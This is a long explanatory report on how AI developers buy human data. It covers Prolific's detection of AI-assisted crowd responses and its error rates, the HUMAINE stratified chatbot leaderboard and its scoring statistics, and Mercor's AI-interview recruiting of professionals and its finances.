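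Prolific reports that its check has 78.9% recall and a 0.6% false-positive rate, which is normally the share of genuine responses that get flagged. It tells clients that a flag is correct 98.7% of the time, but this holds only where AI-assisted responses are about as common as they were in Prolific's test. If 100 of 10,000 written responses (1%) were AI-assisted, the check would catch about 79 of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 57% of the flags (79 of 138) would then be correct.

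It may be lower still. Prolific's precision, recall and overall accuracy of 88.4% fit together only if about half the responses in the test were AI-generated and about 1.1% of the genuine ones got a flag. With that rate, precision in the example drops to 42%. (The 0.6% would roughly fit if Prolific had divided the false flags by all the responses tested, including the AI-generated ones.)

Recall also depends on what the detector covers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions are AI-assisted, and in five of them the contributor used a chatbot only for multiple-choice questions. The LLM check works only on free text, so it can catch at most the other five, whatever its precision. With 78.9% recall on those five, it would catch about four.

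The split is realistic. Sehgal and colleagues found that 52.6% of AI-assisted submissions had AI help with choices, ratings or exact answers. Some of these also had AI-assisted free text, which the check might catch, but 42.5% of all AI-assisted submissions had no AI-assisted free text.

This gap matters a great deal for preference data because picking the better of two answers and scoring an answer on a rubric are both multiple-choice tasks. A nurse can ask ChatGPT which answer is safer and then click A without pasting anything into the form. The developer then trains its model on ChatGPT's judgement instead of the nurse's judgement it paid for. The client and vendor could still compare her choices with those of other nurses or with gold tasks, but a good chatbot may do well on both checks.

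### How common AI use is

Published estimates of AI use on Prolific range from below 1% to 45%. Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They asked people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study for their Prolific records, then looked for chats that took place while a task was open. The data covered 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026 by 408 people, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers used a language model to label whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. On a sample of 100 submissions, agreement between its labels and a human's had a kappa of 0.76.

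AI assistance was found in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00%, with no detectable rise over more than three years. Yet 68.4% of contributors had used it at least once. Contributors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, so even very occasional use would show up. Just 21 people accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions.

The researchers declare no competing interests. Their figure could be too low, because 76.5% of the contributors also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't collect. People who rely heavily on AI may also be less willing to share their chat histories. On the other hand, the figure could be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the researchers chose regular ChatGPT users. Even if including other chatbots doubled the figure, it would be about 2%.

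Studies of particular tasks find much more. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) recorded keystrokes from 928 participants in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. They flagged people who pasted text or typed too few keys for the length of their answers, then compared the keystrokes with the answers by hand. About 9% of participants had submitted something they couldn't have typed, despite measures to deter them. Some may have had help from another person instead of a chatbot. This group was more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant. They also outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a client who selected for high scores would have favoured them.

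Task choice probably explains much of the gap between 9% and 1%. Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies, including many in which participants had little to gain from using a chatbot. For *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 Prolific contributors to summarise scientific abstracts, and estimated that about a third used AI. They chose the task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for models. In a second experiment, asking people directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

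The 45% figure comes from a laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), Rilla, Werner and colleagues report "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions", but their case study supports a weaker claim. In a pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were obviously a chatbot's, but the 45% would also include anyone who copied a word to look it up. The later journal version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), describes the 45% as people who copied or pasted.

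In the main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. Only 1.6% wrote "hazelnut", a word the researchers had requested in invisible white text. Neither figure is an upper limit, because the researchers found identical nonsense answers from people who had passed every test.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a stricter rule and flagged a smaller share of Prolific participants. They flagged anyone who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, who pasted text for every open question, or who admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The 8% was four people out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. They flagged none of another 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use AI.

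Agents seem rarer than AI assistance, but the evidence comes largely from Prolific. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 providers and detected agents at a rate of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less everywhere else. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were a problem several times larger than either agents or AI assistance. Prolific funded the study and supplied the main detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Gordon and another author work for Prolific and that a third, David Rothschild of Microsoft Research, used to advise it. Gordon and Rothschild also co-wrote the summarising study, which is one of the less flattering ones for Prolific.

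Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown in 2025 that an agent could pass standard survey checks, declined an invitation to join the project. He told Retraction Watch that outsiders couldn't verify its results without access to the detector. The flagged responses were poor, while the agents that the researchers themselves ran through the survey outperformed people on nearly all measures. Gordon infers that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts and that capable agents are barely present. The same pattern would appear if the detector caught only crude bots and missed capable agents. But the detector succeeded against five capable agents in Gordon's earlier test, so his explanation is more likely, at least for agents of early 2026.

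In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), from universities including Chicago and UCLA, checked participants on seven platforms using tests that had separated AI agents from verified people. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent and people at home fail as rarely as people in a laboratory, agents made up roughly 4% to 40% of the samples. The second assumption is doubtful because people at home are probably less attentive, so some of those who failed may have been careless humans.

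A reasonable starting estimate for the rate of AI assistance on Prolific is about 1%, averaged over all kinds of work. The rate is likely to be several times higher for long written answers, which developers often want from experts.

### The cost to honest contributors

At a false-flag rate of 0.6%, a person who completes 500 free-text tasks with the LLM check switched on would expect three false flags. The errors won't fall evenly, because someone who drafts answers in a separate editor and pastes them in may set off the check repeatedly. Denison writes that Prolific investigates people who repeatedly fail, even when clients approve their work. Sehgal and colleagues recommend more of this tracking across studies, because a few people account for most of the AI use. That is sensible, but an honest person with an unusual way of working would build up the same sort of record as someone who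 uses AI.

Disabled contributors are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged as bots. Prolific tells clients not to use the bot check in studies that require accessibility tools, because it may flag real people. This guidance does not protect someone who uses such a tool in an ordinary study.

Clients also act on their own suspicions. Of the 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had seen responses they believed were AI-generated. Of those 44, 38.6% rejected submissions and the same share blocked workers, often on unverifiable evidence. In *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?*, Prolific warns clients that home-made tests are not in themselves grounds for rejection. It notes that hidden white text can wrongly flag people who use dark mode, and that typing-speed checks can wrongly flag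 fast typists.

The guarantee itself does not discourage clients from rejecting flagged submissions, because they receive the double credit whether they approve or reject them. If a client rejects the work of a contributor whom the bot check wrongly flagged, the contributor loses the pay and gets a mark against their quality score.

Prolific can also put an account on hold, for instance after many rejections, a failed identity check or the use of a VPN, which hides a computer's location. Prolific's *Why is my participant account on hold?* says that it won't give the specific reason, because that could help people get round its checks. This makes it hard for contributors to write a good appeal. An appeal can take four weeks or longer, and a refusal is final, apart from any legal rights the contributor has. While they wait, contributors can withdraw what they have already earned but can't take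 on new work. Haycraft Mee says staff also spot-check banned accounts and overturn unfair decisions, which helps people whose appeals failed if their accounts are among those checked.

The face scans burden all contributors, including those no check has ever flagged. Contributors must give an outside company new images of their faces whenever Prolific asks, which requires a working camera and decent light. The hour starts when the request appears, so someone who submits a task and then leaves to collect a child from school may come home to a frozen account and have to repeat the whole entry process.

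## HUMAINE: ranking models with a stratified sample

After confirming that its contributors are real people, a client has to decide whose opinions it wants. The best-known rankings of chatbots by human preference count the votes of whoever visits a website. Prolific's researchers instead built HUMAINE, a ranking in which people from fixed demographic groups talk to two unnamed models and choose between them. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 participants in the US and the UK, who compared 28 models and gave 119,890 judgements. The researchers recruited ordinary users rather than professionals because they wanted to know what the public prefers.

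### Filling 22 groups

The researchers divided the US and UK populations by age, ethnicity and politics. Each country had three age bands (18–34, 35–54 and 55 or over) and four ethnic groups. The US had three political groups and the UK had five, making 22 groups in all. The researchers sought about 1,000 people for each group, according to Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier account of the project. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about 40 from a group that makes up 4% of the population, far too few to rank 28 models.

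The groups overlap. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three and could take part once for each, with full pay every time. Each comparison can also count towards several groups, so about 24,000 comparisons were enough to give every group between 1,848 and 2,636.

Filling each group does not balance the pooled votes, because someone recruited to fill an age group also adds votes to an ethnic group. Prolific released the votes, and other researchers analysed a subset covering 15 models in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). The largest ethnic group in that subset has 14,266 votes and the smallest has 1,392.

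### One conversation with two models

Contributors chat with two models side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B", about any topic from their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. Each message they type into a single box goes to both models, and they must exchange at least three turns before they can vote. The median conversation had six turns, and the median session took about 15 minutes, which would earn a contributor £2.25 at Prolific's recommended rate of £9 an hour. On that basis, contributors' pay for the whole study would be about £54,000 before fees. That is far less than the $500,000 contract Lambert describes, but the work was also much simpler.

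Petrova and colleagues chose the single box because separate conversations would diverge. If one model gave a short answer and the other a long tutorial, contributors would ask each different follow-up questions and end up comparing two different conversations. The drawback is that people don't normally talk to two assistants at once. If Model A asks about the budget for a trip while Model B has already written the itinerary, no single reply will suit both.

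Contributors then answer five questions by choosing A, B or tie. The first four cover task performance and reasoning, communication style, the flow of the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asks for the overall winner. The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 scales. The researchers reduced the 30 scales to four using factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together.

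Even those four overlap heavily. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers data up to June 2026, reports that a single factor explained 65% of the variation across the five answers. People who like a model overall tend to favour it on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. The 119,890 judgements are five answers to each of 23,978 comparisons, so they hold much less information than 119,890 separate votes would.

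During the conversation, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini checks for one-word messages, repeated pasting, abrupt changes of topic and attempts to game the system. It first gives the contributor feedback, and a third warning ends their participation. Fewer than 1.6% of the sample were removed this way. The model checks only the conversation, so it wouldn't detect someone who chatted sensibly and then voted at random.

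### Choosing the pairs

Twenty-eight models make 378 possible pairs. The researchers ran a separate tournament for each of the 22 groups, with an average of about 1,090 comparisons per tournament. An even spread would have given each pair fewer than three.

HUMAINE used a version of TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed to match players in online games. It keeps an estimate of each model's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every vote. The software then favours pairs whose result is hard to predict, because a match between the best and worst models would provide very little information.

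Adaptive pairing makes raw win rates misleading because strong models are mostly compared with other strong models. A model that wins 55% of its matches against the top five may be better than one that wins 65% against the bottom five. The researchers therefore need a formula that accounts for each opponent's strength.

### From votes to scores

The Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to fit reward models, does this but has no place for ties. The researchers therefore use an extension with a third outcome, in which η (eta) is model A's advantage over model B:

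P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z = e^η + e^−η + ν, which makes the three chances add up to 1. The number ν (nu) measures how readily people call a tie, and each of the five questions has its own. Setting ν to zero gives back the plain Bradley-Terry formula, with η as half the gap between the two models' scores.

Two equally good models tie 10% of the time if ν is 0.22 and 65% of the time if it is 3.7. If model A has an advantage of 0.5, it wins 66.6% of comparisons, ties 8.9% and loses 24.5% with the lower ν. With the higher ν, it wins 27.7%, ties 62.1% and loses 10.2%. A wins 73% of the comparisons that aren't ties in both cases, but on the question with the higher ν, most people see no difference between the models.

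The advantage also depends on who is voting:

η = (θA − θB) + α(uA − uB)

Here θ (theta) is a model's baseline skill, uA is the sum of A's adjustments for the contributor's age group, ethnic group and political group, and uB is the same sum for B. The constant α is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and keeps the three sets of adjustments from having too much weight. In an invented example, A's baseline is 0.2 higher than B's, but people over 55 mark A down by 0.3 and B up by 0.1. For them η is 0.2 + 0.58 × (−0.4), or about −0.03, so B is slightly ahead.

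A small group can show large differences by chance. To guard against this, the researchers estimate all the age adjustments together, and do the same for ethnicity and politics. This allows large adjustments when the age groups differ consistently, but pulls them towards zero when the groups barely differ.

Adding the adjustments assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Labour supporter as on a Reform UK supporter. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. Combinations of traits explained 7% of the variation for age and politics in the US but almost 50% for politics and ethnicity in the UK, where one combination had only 26 observations. They kept the simpler formula because a typical combination of all three traits had only 105 observations, so modelling combinations risked fitting noise. That is a fair reason, but a test on ties doesn't show whether combinations change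 which model wins.

### Reweighting the votes

Post-stratification means reweighting the results so that each group counts by its share of the population. The figures in this example are invented.

| Age group | Prefer model A | Share of sample | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 70% | 28% |
| 35–54 | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| 55+ | 40% | 10% | 39% |

In the sample, A wins with 56% of the votes:

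0.70 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.56

At population shares, it loses with 48.9%:

0.28 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.50 + 0.39 × 0.40 = 0.489

Nobody has changed their mind. The first sample simply had too many young people in it.

The correction makes the result less precise. Each vote from the oldest group now counts 3.9 times and each vote from the youngest 0.4 times, so in a sample of 1,000, a hundred older people account for 39% of the result. By a standard approximation, the reweighted sample is about as precise as 460 equally weighted votes. If the client had recruited the three groups in equal numbers, the same reweighting would have left a sample about as precise as 980 equally weighted votes. Stratifying during recruitment is therefore useful even when the client plans to reweight afterwards.

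HUMAINE applies the census weights to the skill adjustments, not to vote percentages. The researchers average each model's adjustments, weighted by population share, and add the result to its baseline. They then calculate the model's expected score if it played every other model once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

Reweighting can't correct for participants who differ from the rest of their demographic group. If the over-55s who join Prolific are keener on chatbots than other people their age, giving each of them a weight of 3.9 magnifies that bias.

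### Where the groups differed

Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

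Leaderboard ranks can exaggerate such differences. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in skill could move one several places. Each model also had only about 150 comparisons within a typical group, so its raw win rate had a margin of error of about eight percentage points. But this noise affects all three kinds of group, so it doesn't easily explain why models moved about twice as far between age groups as between groups of the other two kinds. In their earlier account, the researchers acknowledged that group differences were not large enough to fundamentally alter the top of the ranking.

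In a later report, Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. This seems to weaken the case for demographic sampling, but Prolific argues that a weak influence on individuals can still matter for a group. Suppose 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer model A. Someone's age would hardly help predict their vote, yet A would win among the young and lose among the old. Rankings also differ between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three or four places higher in the US than in the UK, while the Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank three or four places higher in the UK.

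The causes of disagreement are less clear. Prolific's researchers could predict which answer someone would choose only about 66% of the time, and information about the person barely helped. But on a different data set, *What's in My Human Feedback* (Movva et al., 2026) improved predictions by fitting weights to each annotator. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al.) traced most disagreements to causes such as unclear tasks and response style, which a demographic filter would not remove.

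Some questions also separated the models better than others. Contributors called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have been about equally safe, or that safety may not have come up in many of the conversations. The second explanation seems more likely, given how many people chose to discuss sport or cooking. The researchers recommend separate tests on sensitive topics, where contributors would have something to judge.

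### The leaderboard in mid-2026

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the paper's 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best on the overall question. DeepSeek's V3 ranked second. By June 2026 the leaderboard had 51 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen to fifth.

| Place, June 2026 | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google |
| 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google |
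| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google |
| 6 | Grok 4.20 beta | xAI |

Prolific added three more models on 10 July, the day after OpenAI released them. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that more than 2,000 people had tested them within a day. The top of the ranking did not change. Terra, which OpenAI built for everyday tasks, came 27th of 54, while Sol, its model for difficult reasoning, came 38th. Each had about 1,100 comparisons, which gives a win rate a margin of error of about three percentage points. Bhatia therefore advises readers to place Terra somewhere in the twenties rather than rely on its exact rank. The July ranking predates newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

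Sol's low ranking is weak evidence about its ability to do hard technical work. Fewer than 3% of the conversations involved technical assistance, and about four in ten votes on task performance were ties. When both models can plan a holiday competently, people choose the one they enjoy talking to. That result matters for developing a general chatbot, but it is of little use for choosing a model to write software.

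### Open voting sites and PRISM

The obvious comparison is with LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where anyone can compare two anonymous models and vote. Petrova and colleagues object that its voters select themselves, often judge after very little conversation and give only a single verdict. They also call the votes "binary", which isn't quite right because voters can call a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes this option in describing a collection of Arena votes.

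Prolific also cites *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper that criticised popular voting sites for undisclosed private testing, unequal access to data and uneven removal of models. Private testing can inflate a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer privately enters ten equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each version's score by 10 points in either direction. If the developer publishes only the highest-scoring version and keeps its score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. A stratified sample wouldn't prevent this, but rescoring the chosen version with fresh votes would.

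One advantage of self-selected voters is that they often bring questions they want answered, while Prolific's contributors have to think of a topic because they are paid to. Stratification also didn't change the winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro was top of LMArena too when the first HUMAINE results came out, according to BGR's *These 7 AI Chatbots Are Better Than ChatGPT, According To Users*. The next places went to two Claude models on LMArena and to DeepSeek and Magistral on HUMAINE. The difference may come from the sampling, the longer conversations or the different set of models.

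PRISM, a data set that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, covers far more countries than HUMAINE, with far fewer people. About 1,500 contributors from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models, and the researchers linked the ratings to a survey of each person's background and values. That averages 20 people per country, too few to rank models separately in most of them. HUMAINE can compare age groups within Britain but has no data on Brazil. The PRISM researchers also asked contributors to hold some conversations about values or controversial subjects, which is close to what Petrova and colleagues now recommend for judging safety.

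Results from PRISM can differ from those of open voting. *HumT DumT* (2025) found a stronger preference against a human-like tone in PRISM than in votes collected by LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena. A developer who trained on PRISM would therefore get a somewhat different idea of how a model should talk than one who trained on the LMSYS votes. The difference can't be attributed to sampling alone, because the two sources also differ in topics and rating methods.

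### Objections to HUMAINE

Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that two countries cannot represent the world, and say they were limited by their budget and the need for census data. According to Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals*, the pool now extends to the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East, North Africa and Chinese expatriates, but expatriates are a poor substitute for a sample of people living in China.

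The researchers did not stratify by gender, education or income, though they list the first two and socioeconomic status as possible additions. Age divided people more than the other two traits they used, but a trait they left out could divide people even more. Adding groups would still not make the contributors a random sample, because people who avoid computers or have no time for surveys are missing from every group.

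Lay contributors are also poorly placed to judge safety. About 13% of the conversations concerned health or medicine, where an answer can sound careful but contain a dangerous mistake. Prolific later found that better-calibrated answers, whose confidence better matched what they could support, were slightly less likely to win. The more flattering answer had about a 53% chance of winning an otherwise even match. This effect is small, but a developer who trains on these preferences would reward flattery many thousands of times. Prolific has since started HUMAINE Health, described in its *Leaderboards*, in which practising clinicians check the advice that members of the public have judged.

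Press coverage has made the trust results sound firmer than they are. VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing* describes a "trust score" that rose from 16% to 69% between two Gemini models. The score appears to be the probability that a model ranks first on trust, not the share of people who trusted it. A model could be almost certain to rank first even if most people who compared it with a rival saw no difference in trust.

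VentureBeat also calls the study "vendor-neutral". Prolific doesn't make any of the models, so it has no obvious reason to favour Google over OpenAI. But it sells access to stratified samples of people, which the paper argues developers need, and all three authors work for the company. The work has some outside checks. Petrova and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and other researchers can recalculate the ranking from the released votes. Prolific also published the finding that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge, which doesn't help it sell demographic filters. It keeps the conversations private so that developers can't train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether contributors preferred the better answers.

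## Mercor: recruiting professionals with AI interviews

HUMAINE's contributors could say which chatbot they preferred, but few could have caught a wrong dose or a badly drafted contract. Developers who need professional judgement often buy it from Mercor, a San Francisco marketplace for hiring doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded it in 2023, when they were 19, to match overseas engineers with American technology firms, and soon built an AI interviewer to screen the engineers. They then changed the business because so many AI developers asked for professionals to produce training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all been clients.

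### From advert to first task

The most detailed account of how people get this work is *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One worker, "Katya", had moved from journalism into content marketing, where AI then took over much of the work. On LinkedIn she saw an ad from a company called Crossing Hurdles for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which asked her to talk on camera to an AI named Melvin. She closed the tab because she thought it looked like a scam.

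A few weeks later, still out of work, she got a message inviting her to apply, and this time she did the interview. Melvin, a male voice with no face, seemed to have read her CV and asked specific questions about it. Mercor also finds people through referrals, for which it pays several hundred dollars. One screenwriter found the company through a link a colleague had posted in a Writers Guild Facebook group.

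Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, describes the interview as a 20-minute video call in which the AI goes through the candidate's CV, tests particular skills and asks follow-up questions. Some roles also require candidates to analyse a model's answers in writing, using a rubric. Candidates can retake an interview up to three times. A pass carries over to similar roles, so a physician who has done well on diagnostic reasoning doesn't have to be tested on it again for each project.

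Katya's offer came a few weeks after the interview, and she signed at once. Before new contributors can log any hours, they must complete identity and background checks, sign a work agreement and a second agreement covering confidentiality and ownership of what they write, fill in a tax form, and set up a payment account. Katya also had to install monitoring software.

Mercor added her to a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote prompts that someone might give a chatbot, an ideal reply to each, and a rubric defining what made the reply ideal. Each task took several hours, and other contributors then reviewed it. Managers referred to the developer only as "the client". Katya liked the work and the pay, and had been saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced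 that it was over.

Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later.

Other contributors write out each step of their reasoning in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, so that a model can learn to follow the same steps. Some write "stumpers", requests that the client's model will fail. These have become harder to write as the models have improved. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, a team of professionals such as consultants role-plays an office for several days and produces a hundred or more emails, forecasts and slide decks for an imaginary company. A second team then uses those documents to devise tasks that a model fails.

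### The same project from the client's side

The client says what kind of people and data it wants, and Mercor finds the people, pays them and bills the client at a higher rate.

People across the industry told Dzieza how a typical order goes. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and asks a vendor for chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and the vendor pauses the project while the developer trains on it and looks at the results. The developer may then ask for something slightly different, keep only the organic chemists, decide it has enough data or switch to another vendor. New instructions often make each task take longer than the vendor assumed in its quote, so the vendor cuts hourly pay or pushes people to work faster.

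Lambert described the same cycle from the buyer's side, with clients throwing out much of the early data as their goals narrow. Waiting to see whether one batch helps before paying for the next is good experimental practice, but the chemists see only an empty task list, and their managers may know little more. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that clients keep vendors in the dark, "so we inevitably keep the contributors in the dark".

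### What an AI interview can verify

An interviewer, human or AI, can find out in 20 minutes whether someone can explain their work, but not how carefully they will grade their fortieth answer of the day. A medical licence has to be confirmed with whoever issued it.

The best evidence on AI interviews as a test of skill comes from micro1, a competitor of Mercor. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on applicants for junior technical jobs. Two of its authors were university researchers and two were from micro1, including the chief executive. In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates took an AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate to recruiters who saw the AI's report or recruiters who saw only the CV and a score based on it. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had chosen whom then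 interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

The samples of finalists were small, so the estimates are imprecise. The true gain in the first experiment could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points. The second experiment, which used the interview in a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants, gave a gain of 20 points, with a range from slightly below zero to 43.

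Much of the benefit seems to come from catching exaggeration. In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill, such as JavaScript, in which the AI found no ability. An independent expert who watched 60 recordings agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency. So an AI interviewer can catch someone who claims a skill they lack, but the study has no evidence on whether it can tell an excellent cardiologist from a mediocre one, which is much harder. Mercor mostly supplies experienced people, and in the researchers' historical data, the AI's ratings improved predictions less for experienced candidates than for junior ones, whose CVs contain less information.

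A larger study, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), tested whether an AI can conduct job interviews. The researchers worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who had passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed each interview and a standardised test before deciding whom to hire.

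Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a 12% increase. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The 2026 revision adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. The company's recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. Applicants reported gender discrimination less often after AI interviews (3.30% compared with 5.98%), and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. However, 5% of applicants ended an AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

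Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company after the study ended. The researchers had registered their study plan in advance and they disclosed his role, so it gives little reason to doubt the numbers.

The result is harder to apply to Mercor. An interview is a fair sample of customer-service work because agents talk to strangers all day, whereas a lawyer who writes rubrics works alone and in writing. Staying in a job for a month is also a poor measure of whether someone's judgements are correct. In the experiment, the AI only asked the questions, but Contrary Research describes Mercor's agent as evaluating candidates too. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) argues that each stronger claim about a recruitment system needs its own new evidence, not a broader interpretation of an existing score.

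AI interviews may also put off the people a client most wants, since professionals who already have plenty of work have less reason to do one. About 75% of the applicants Aka and colleagues invited to an AI interview never completed it. The researchers think this mostly screened for motivation, but they also cite a field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), in which requiring a recorded, AI-assessed interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, with the largest losses among women and the most qualified.

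Retakes add another problem. Suppose an unqualified candidate has a 20% chance of passing on any one attempt. If one pass is enough, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once in four attempts (the original and three retakes) is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

Practice would raise it. Retakes are fair to a good candidate whose connection failed, but Mercor reuses the result across roles, so one lucky pass could let someone into several projects.

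Clients would most like to know whether people with higher interview scores go on to produce better data, but no such comparison seems to be public. Mercor is well placed to make one, since it has the interviews and can also review the work. Even so, its records would give an incomplete answer because they only cover the work of people it admitted. To measure how much the interview contributes, Mercor would have to admit some low scorers at random and compare their work with everyone else's, ideally using reviewers who don't know the scores.

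### Where the money goes

In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported on a financial document from Mercor. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Losing one of these customers would hurt Mercor, and Meta had already suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March.

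Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contributors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are consistent with an older report, cited by Contrary Research, that Mercor added about 35% to contributors' pay. At that rate, Mercor would charge $114.75 for an hour that pays the contributor $85 and keep $29.75, or 26% of the price. To reach a 33% margin on the same hour, it would have to charge about $127.

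The company expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contributors' pay were the only direct cost, they would receive 44 cents of each dollar that clients spend in 2030, down from about 67. Investors are therefore betting on contributors getting a smaller share. Hourly pay need not fall, because Mercor also plans to sell more evaluation and training services to ordinary businesses, and it can sell the same expert-written test more than once.

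Hourly rates vary widely. The top three in this table come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting about AI-training recruiters in general.

| Work | Dollars an hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights law | up to 400 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Condensed-matter physics | 170 | Advertised, October 2026 |
| Software engineering | up to 120 | Advertised, October 2026 |
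| All Mercor experts | 85 | Average, October 2025 |
| Copywriting | from 45 | Katya's LinkedIn advert |
| Tagging Instagram videos | 21, then 16 | Paid by Mercor, late 2025 |

A rate of "up to" $400 may apply to very few people, and none of these figures includes the hours spent waiting for work.

Mercor announced a funding round on 10 November 2026. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, puts the round at $750 million and the valuation at $20 billion, twice that of October 2025. Part of the money went to buying employees' shares rather than expanding the business. Later that month, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hoped to win Chinese model developers as clients.

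Foody also writes of "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train models. Dzieza reports that only around 30,000 work in a given week, which is 0.6% of five million. Lora Kelley also reports 30,000 contributors in a New York Times article, which The Star reprinted as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). She writes that they share more than $4 million a day, which is about $930 a week each, or 11 hours of work at $85 an hour.

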